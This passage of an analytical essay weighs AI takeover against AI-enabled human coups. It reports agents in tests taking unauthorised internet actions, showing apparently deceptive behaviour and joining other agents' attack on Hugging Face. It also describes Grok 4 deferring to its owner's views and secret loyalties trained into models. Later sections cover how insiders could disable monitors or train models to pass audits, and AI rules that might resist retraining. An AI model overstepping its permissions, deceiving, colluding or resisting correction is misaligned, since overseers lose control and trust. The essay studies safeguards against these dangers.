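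All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed some factors that may have contributed: AISI had turned off safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online.

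The agents were again trying to complete a task, this time for a tester instead of a developer. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended the tests. Only the developers could retrain Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI could stop the agents without retraining them because it controlled the computers and connections they were using.

AISI's and Anthropic's rates of unauthorised action are not directly comparable, because the two organisations counted different things. AISI's rate was about 8 per cent of runs (10 ÷ 122), and Anthropic's was 0.004 per cent (6 ÷ 141,006). Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and AISI's total would have been zero by that standard. AISI also let its agents use the internet, while most of Anthropic's tests were supposed to be offline. The figures also do not show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because a single run could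 produce several actions and the models may not have had the same number of attempts.

### Grok 4 and apparent loyalty

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. This looked like loyalty to its owner.

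xAI said it hadn't intended this. By its account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to agree with them. xAI then changed the model's instructions so that it would stop relying on their stated views.

A user who wanted an independent answer was getting one shaped by Musk's opinions. According to xAI, the model had worked out for itself whose views should count. If that is right, Musk was not a hidden principal, because a secret loyalty has to be deliberate. Users could also see the searches, which is how they discovered his influence on the answers. But outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of the cause, because a model trained to favour Musk might have made exactly the same searches.

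xAI could correct the behaviour once it was public, so the company was still in charge of the model. That would not have reassured anyone worried about xAI's owner. A model that defers to its owner is no threat to him, so users and the public are the ones who need some way to notice the deference.

A loyalty deliberately trained into a model could be much harder to find. Researchers have trained narrow secret loyalties into small open models, and audits have often missed them. But none of the incidents of 2026 appears to have involved a secret loyalty.

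### Whether a model would help someone seize power

The incidents provide little evidence about how a model would respond if a president or chief executive asked it to help them take power illegitimately, because no person made such a request. The closest comparison is with the agents that recruited one another to attack Hugging Face. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 25 had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, so a model may take part in something even after objecting to it in its reasoning. But these agents shared a goal with those who recruited them, and a model might treat a general's request quite differently.

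Measuring this properly would take more than asking a model to plan a coup and recording whether it refused. A leader could divide the plan into requests that each looked like ordinary work, such as ranking officials by loyalty or drafting an emergency law. He could also keep asking. If a model refused 95 per cent of the time and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 40 times would have an 87 per cent chance of getting help at least once:

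1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

OpenAI found in early experiments that its agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the same instructions and software as the versions its customers use. The automatic reviewer it offers customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI produced these results itself, but if they hold up, ordinary customers are much less likely than testers to see this behaviour.

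We can learn much less from these results about a coup led from inside an AI company. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives and officials, who might be able to use a model without the safeguards applied to customers, as the testers did. The unusual conditions of these tests could be normal for those executives and officials. The public version's refusal rate would therefore be a poor guide to what the model would do for the people best placed to misuse it.

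## How the answer changes risk estimates and safeguards

Tests of current models can't show how likely a takeover is, so the available figures are guesses by researchers who have thought about the question. Each guess covers a particular kind of holder and rests on its own assumptions, so adding two of them can count the same catastrophe twice.

### What the estimates cover

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent. They are thinking of someone who effectively rules the world, and their guesses are conditional on there being no AI takeover. Anyone who wants to compare them with the chance of an AI takeover first has to remove this condition:

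chance of a chief executive becoming dictator = chance of no AI takeover × chance of a dictator if there is no AI takeover

Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30 per cent. The overall chance of a chief executive becoming dictator is then between 1.4 per cent (0.7 × 2) and 14 per cent (0.7 × 20). In 1,000 possible futures, the outcomes would be:

| Outcome | With the lowest guess (2%) | With the highest guess (20%) |
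|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 300 | 300 |
| A chief executive becomes dictator | 14 | 140 |
| Neither | 686 | 560 |

Adding 20 per cent to 30 per cent would put the combined risk at 50 per cent instead of 44. The error grows with the chance of an AI takeover. If that chance were 80 per cent, adding the two risks would give 100 per cent instead of 84.

Members of the team disagree, and their estimates range from 2 to 20 per cent. The team says the probability would be higher if it included groups of conspirators as well as lone executives. It also thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is so hard that developers can solve it only during a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would then be watching the company closely. So a reader who thinks alignment is harder than the team does should change both numbers in the calculation, not just the 30 per cent.

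Tom Davidson's best-known estimate is for a different event, an AI-enabled coup in the United States. In an interview reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he put the risk over the next 30 years at about 10 per cent, compared with around 2 per cent based on political trends alone. He gave no figure for the next five years but thought nobody could rule out a coup in that time. He thought companies might automate AI research within three years, and a few people might control a superintelligent system a year after that.

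In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson again put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, this time without a time span. He called the number "very made up" and gave roughly the same one for AI takeover. He reasoned that some of the conditions for a coup are likely, such as only a few companies developing superintelligence, but that a couple of others might have a 40 per cent chance each, such as an executive being willing to do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, and the plan working technically. Two such conditions give 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), before accounting for the likelier ones. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, since a company's leaders and a president could each attempt a coup by a different route.

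| | AI Futures Project | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| **Who takes power** | A chief executive | A small group, such as a president's or a company's inner circle |
| **Over what** | The world | The United States |
| **By when** | No date | Within 30 years, in one of the two interviews |
| **Assumption about AI takeover** | It doesn't happen | None stated |
| **Estimate** | 2–20% | About 10% |

An American chief executive who seized his own country and then the rest of the world would belong in both columns, so adding them would count him twice. Many of the coups in Davidson's estimate might also never extend beyond one country. If a quarter of them led to world domination, his 10 per cent would imply a 2.5 per cent chance of a world dictator by that route. The quarter is only an illustration, but some such adjustment is needed to estimate the chance of a decisive strategic advantage from his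 figure.

Davidson thinks a coup would make world domination more likely. He said on AXRP that without a coup, the United States probably wouldn't dominate everyone else completely, even if it led in AI. His reasons are that many of the groups that share power there believe in democracy and trade, and that its AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad cheaply. A dictator could force those companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices, and could run foreign policy purely to gain control. Davidson also thinks the risk of this kind of coup is very large in China and Russia, because their leaders already face so few checks. The American figure doesn't include those countries.

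The safest way to avoid double counting is to choose a place and a date, then count each possible future once, by who controls that place on that date. For example, a future in which AI systems discard a leader in 2045 counts as human control in 2040, if he can still stop them then, and as AI control in 2050.

### The lesser-evil argument

Estimates of this kind don't show which takeover would be worse. In a note to the online summary of his report with colleagues, Davidson wrote that preventing AI-enabled coups would be well worth doing even if a human takeover was only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem. A reader objected that if a human takeover was that much less bad, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". The reader argued that it could prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to develop AI, which causes much of the risk.

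The dispute is easier to follow with numbers. Set the loss from an AI takeover at 1, the loss from a human takeover at h, and the loss if nobody takes over at 0. Let d be the share of additional human takeovers that happen in place of AI takeovers. The rest replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. Each additional human takeover costs h and, on average, saves d:

change in expected loss = h − d

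With h = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the change is −0.1, so the additional human takeover does good on balance. With d = 0.05, the change is +0.05, and the takeover does harm. Davidson's point about neglect implies that extra effort will prevent more coups, but preventing them makes things worse if d is greater than h.

Another reader suggested that human takeovers would be good for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10 per cent. This follows only if human takeovers are equally likely to replace any other future, in which case d is the chance of AI takeover.

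Finnveden replied that human takeovers would mostly replace futures with no takeover at all, because a misaligned AI would usually keep the power that a coup gave it. Suppose AI would take over in 30 of 100 futures, and somebody attempts a coup in all 100. In 70 of them, the AI is aligned and gives power to the coup's leader. In the other 30, the AI is misaligned, and it keeps power in 27 and gives it to the leader in three. There are then 73 human takeovers, only three of which replaced an AI takeover, so d is about 0.04 (3 ÷ 73) instead of 0.3. With h = 0.1, the supposed benefit of 0.2 becomes a harm of about 0.06.

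The value of d also depends on how far a coup would end the international race. Finnveden conceded that a coup leader might not be able to end it if it was very tight. Another participant expected reckless competition between countries to continue, which would leave more of the original AI risk in place.

The formula so far assumes that human rulers stay in charge. If a share q of them later lose control to AI, those takeovers cost 1 instead of h:

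change in expected loss = (1 − q)h + q − d

With h = 0.1, d = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the change is +0.17 (0.07 + 0.3 − 0.2). If h and d stay the same, the benefit disappears once q passes about 11 per cent. The lesser-evil argument therefore needs rulers who are fairly harmless and can also keep control of their AI permanently.

Davidson's reply mostly concerns q, because attempting a coup tends to weaken the leader's control of his AI. It also points to a loss that the formula omits. Some attempts will hand power directly to an AI that would otherwise never have had the chance to take it, and the formula doesn't count these as human takeovers. One such case for every ten successful human takeovers would add 0.1 to the expected loss, enough to cancel the whole benefit in the first example.

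He also argued that the possibility of a human takeover does harm even if nobody attempts one. When the winner of a race could gain a personal decisive strategic advantage and the loser could be completely dominated, everyone has more reason to race and therefore to neglect alignment. Measures that made human takeover impossible would remove part of that incentive.

These replies greatly weaken the lesser-evil argument but don't refute it. Someone who expects a ruler to end the race for good and keep firm control of a well-aligned AI could still believe that d is greater than h. But they would have to explain why an AI aligned well enough to obey the coup's leader would have been likely to take over without the coup.

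### Whether human takeover could be worse

All these examples set h at 0.1. If h were 1 or more, a human takeover could never be the lesser evil, because d can't be greater than 1. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that h is that high in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as a rough research note.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour, and can monitor it far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He judged the models of early 2025 to be kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and expected future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

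But a person or an AI that takes over the world is unlikely to be typical. Such an AI has probably come out of training that went badly wrong, and Davidson accepts that this could reverse the comparison, because AI values are much more uncertain than human ones. Suppose we score values by how well they would use the future, with higher scores being better. The scores follow bell curves, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 for people, and an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 for AI systems. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average about 21 and the people about 26, even though AI systems score higher overall.

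He then argues that a cut-off like this is misleading. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and lets people correct it, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Developers might fail to make an AI lawful and correctable but still give it reasonably good goals. If the two were unrelated, the AI systems that seized power would still average 60.

A similar selection effect applies to people. Those willing to seize the world for themselves are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange goals might waste the future without wanting anyone to suffer. Davidson also puts a lot of weight on competence. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely intelligent, while a human ruler could make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats.

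Several of these points are open to challenge, and Davidson raises some of the objections himself:

- **Training is changing.** He expected future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for getting results, with less training in kindness and honesty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, which supports this worry.
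- **Absolute power might make a ruler less cruel.** Some people behave badly to get ahead, and would have less reason to once they had everything they wanted.
- **The wrong people might not be the only candidates.** Seizing power with AI could depend more on having the right access than on a talent for intrigue, so it might select less strongly for ruthlessness than past coups did.
- **A ruler could take advice.** A dictator who followed a superintelligent adviser would avoid most blunders. But in The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Davidson said that a ruler could also program his AI to keep agreeing with him.

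The number of rulers also matters. Davidson thinks that ten people in power would be very bad but considerably better than one, because they would hold a wider range of moral views, have to compromise, and be less likely to all be psychopaths. The committee in *AI 2027* should therefore have a lower h than the chief executive who replaces it in the later scenario.

Even for a single ruler, h averages very different outcomes. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive brings peace and prosperity, but the team warns that a real dictatorship could involve a harsher police state or even genocide. Suppose that 80 per cent of dictators would cause a loss of 0.2, 15 per cent a loss of 0.9, and 5 per cent a loss of 4, because their cruelty would make the future worse than an empty one. The average loss is about 0.5 (0.16 + 0.135 + 0.2), and the cruellest 5 per cent account for two-fifths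 of it. Two people who agree about the typical dictator could therefore disagree about h if they disagree about the rare ones.

Setting the loss at 0 whenever nobody takes over may also be too optimistic. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* doubted that US government control of the world would be good, even without a coup. A reader of the coup report had a similar worry about people outside the leading country, who would have no vote in how it used its advantage. If such a future is already bad, less is lost when a dictatorship replaces it.

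There isn't enough evidence to say whether h is greater than 1. The case that AI takeover would be milder depends heavily on how developers train future systems, and the case that human takeover would be milder depends on who gets the opportunity. Anyone who relies on a particular value for h should at least check whether their conclusion still holds with a different one.

### When a safeguard helps against both dangers

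Most safeguards can be judged without settling that question. What matters is how a safeguard changes the chance of each kind of takeover:

change in expected loss = h × (change in the chance of human takeover) + (change in the chance of AI takeover)

The percentage points below are invented to show how the comparison works. A negative total means that the safeguard does good:

| Safeguard | Human takeover | AI takeover | Total if h = 0.1 | Total if h = 1.2 |
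|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of how developers train AI | −2 | −1 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
| One central AI project | +5 | −2 | −1.5 | +4.0 |
| AI that refuses some of its principals' orders | −3 | +1 | +0.7 | −2.6 |

The audits are worthwhile whatever h is, but whether the other two are good or bad depends on h. Finnveden made the same point in the discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues, saying that anyone who thinks human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover has to check carefully how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. Davidson replied that most such measures reduce both risks.

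Alignment audits could reveal a secret loyalty as well as an accidental goal, but only if the auditors look for sabotage. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson proposed contests in which one team tries to give a model a secret loyalty and another tries to find it. Researchers could vary how much of the training the first team controls and whether the second can inspect the data and code. The results would show what access a real auditor needs. For example, an auditor who can only chat with the finished model might lose contests that an auditor with the training records would win.

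He wanted an outside organisation to certify that a company's models had no secret loyalties, and said that no organisation was working on this at the time. Armies and government departments would have good reason to demand such a certificate before relying on a model.

The people who shape a model's behaviour should not be able to see the tests it will face. As Davidson pointed out on AXRP, a team with access to the auditors' code could train a disloyal model to pass. A misaligned AI that ran the company's training could do the same with its successor, so hiding the tests from whoever trains the model helps against both.

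Security against insiders works in a similar way. In the chief-executive scenario, one man with administrator access can turn off the monitors with the help of a few obliging employees. The AI Futures Project suggests that a better-run company would give even its chief executive only the access he needed and require several people to approve sensitive changes. It wants tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the leading companies by the time AI can conceal its goals and align its successors. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system, since whoever did could work out how to get round it. Protection against outside hackers matters too. One reader of the coup report noted that someone who impersonated a trusted official or secretly altered the training code could stage much the same coup.

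Companies could also stop keeping "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request. The chief executive plans his takeover with one that keeps no record of their conversations. The AI Futures Project thinks it may be good to require all sufficiently powerful AI to follow the developer's published rules, even inside the company. Testers sometimes need a model without the usual refusals, but Davidson agreed with a reader that a company could make one for a particular test and delete it afterwards. This would also leave a misaligned AI with fewer unguarded copies of itself to work with.

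Transparency about what AI can do, and about who is using large amounts of computing power, makes it harder for either a person or an AI to prepare in secret. Davidson would have companies and officials disclose their most dangerous uses of AI, such as designing weapons, to the bodies that already check their power, so the public needn't be told everything. He acknowledges that someone who trusted a single company to win the race and solve alignment might think transparency would get in its way, but he doesn't think any company deserves that trust.

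Governments may resist being monitored by their suppliers. Davidson suggests that companies explain monitoring as a way to catch unintended AI behavior. The same monitoring would also let them notice illegal orders. This could be difficult, since in the dispute over Claude Gov the Department of War objected even to limits that existed only on paper. A monitor who reported to a court or legislature might be easier to defend than one who reported to a private company.

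Finally, an army could buy AI from two developers. In Davidson's example, an OpenAI system controls each robot and an Anthropic system can shut it down. If each system had an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, there would be only a 1 per cent chance that both were. The two risks would be much less independent if one person or one AI had tampered with both systems, or if the systems agreed to cooperate.

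### Where the two dangers pull apart

The clearest conflict is over a single central project, which might make AI takeover less likely and human takeover more likely. On AXRP, Davidson added that a project designed to prevent coups might be safer than the barely regulated companies of the time, but he preferred several carefully regulated projects. A government choosing between one project and several needs to know how much danger comes from companies racing each other and how much from the people who would run the merged project. It also needs to know whether it could design checks on the merged project before anyone had an interest in weakening them.

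Strict obedience has the same problem. A system that does whatever its principal says is less likely to take over for its own purposes, but it is what a coup leader needs. Giving the AI firm values might prevent a coup leader from using it, but might also prevent its developers from correcting it. Readers of the coup report disagreed about which risk was worse. One argued that people must always be able to adjust an AI's goals, because an AI with fixed values could lock in a mistake forever and might take over to enforce those values. Another replied that an AI needs at least some values to refuse to help with a coup, and that teaching a highly capable system to resist misuse will gradually give it more.

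Part of this disagreement goes away if refusing an order and resisting correction are treated separately. Assume that training has worked and the AI really follows its rule:

| The AI's rule | If a leader orders a coup | If developers need to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey every order | It helps him | It accepts the correction |
| Refuse illegal orders but accept any retraining | It refuses until he has it retrained | It accepts the correction |
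| Refuse illegal orders and any retraining it considers illegitimate | It refuses | It may resist a correction that people really need |

The second rule keeps people's ability to correct the AI, but its protection against a coup depends on the procedure for retraining. An executive who can order new training alone can remove the refusal before asking for help, but he may not be able to if he needs the agreement of several people who don't answer to him. The third rule doesn't depend on such a procedure, but it makes the AI the judge of who may correct it, which is dangerous if its judgement is wrong.

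Telling an AI to do nothing when it is unsure can also be unsafe. An inactive system can't seize power for itself, but its inaction can let a coup succeed. In Davidson's example, 10 per cent of an army's AI systems are secretly loyal to one person, and the other 90 per cent stand aside in a constitutional crisis. The loyal 10 per cent could then win without a fight.

Requiring AI to follow the law is a more promising limit on both rulers and machines, but the law is sometimes unclear. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, joked that he was only 90 per cent sure the US Air Force was constitutional, since the constitution mentions only an army and a navy. He also noted that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law. If a region with wide public support tried to break away today, soldiers would have to decide whether to stop it. An AI army would already have some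 answer built in, even if nobody considered the question during training.

Davidson accepted that strict legality could make bad governments too stable. He suggested that an AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, so that judges who joined a coup couldn't order the AI to help. Somebody would still have to decide what counted as good faith, and a misaligned system could use the vagueness as cover.

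People can use the fear of a coup to justify their own. One reader imagined leaders who put their allies in charge of AI companies, or sped up the race with China, so that any takeover would be by their own side. Such measures would protect against a particular rival but make a human takeover more likely overall. A better test of a safeguard is whether it would also restrain the person who introduces it.

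### What a developer's written rules can do

Developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A rule in such a document against helping anyone gain power illegitimately could stop an ordinary customer, but the people with the best chance of staging a coup may also be able to change the rule.

The AI Futures Project describes two ways this could happen. Current documents are long and often vague about what to do when their instructions conflict. A chief executive could quietly edit the version used inside the company so that it settled such conflicts in his favour, while the public saw only a summary. Or he might act almost openly, if the rules never made clear whether the model should ultimately be loyal to him, and the employees who noticed either supported him or felt unable to object.

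A rule that condemns coups may still fail to stop one from inside the company if it doesn't cover the company's own leaders, if models used only inside the company don't have to follow it, or if outsiders can't confirm that the published version is the one used in training. It also gives little protection against anyone who can change it alone.

A model may not follow a written rule, even a good one. If the AI is misaligned, the document only states what the developers wanted. OpenBrain's Spec doesn't constrain Agent-4 in either *AI 2027* or the chief-executive scenario. Audits check whether the model's behaviour matches the written rule, so they matter for both dangers.

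Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They expect limits built into the technology and oversight by a separate branch of government to last longer than promises the leader can withdraw alone. They also think many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, so a safeguard might work by preventing that opportunity. This is a reason to introduce safeguards early, while no one yet knows who would benefit from their absence and even powerful people might want protection from one another. A misaligned AI wouldn't be party to an agreement on safeguards, but it would face the same audits and access controls.
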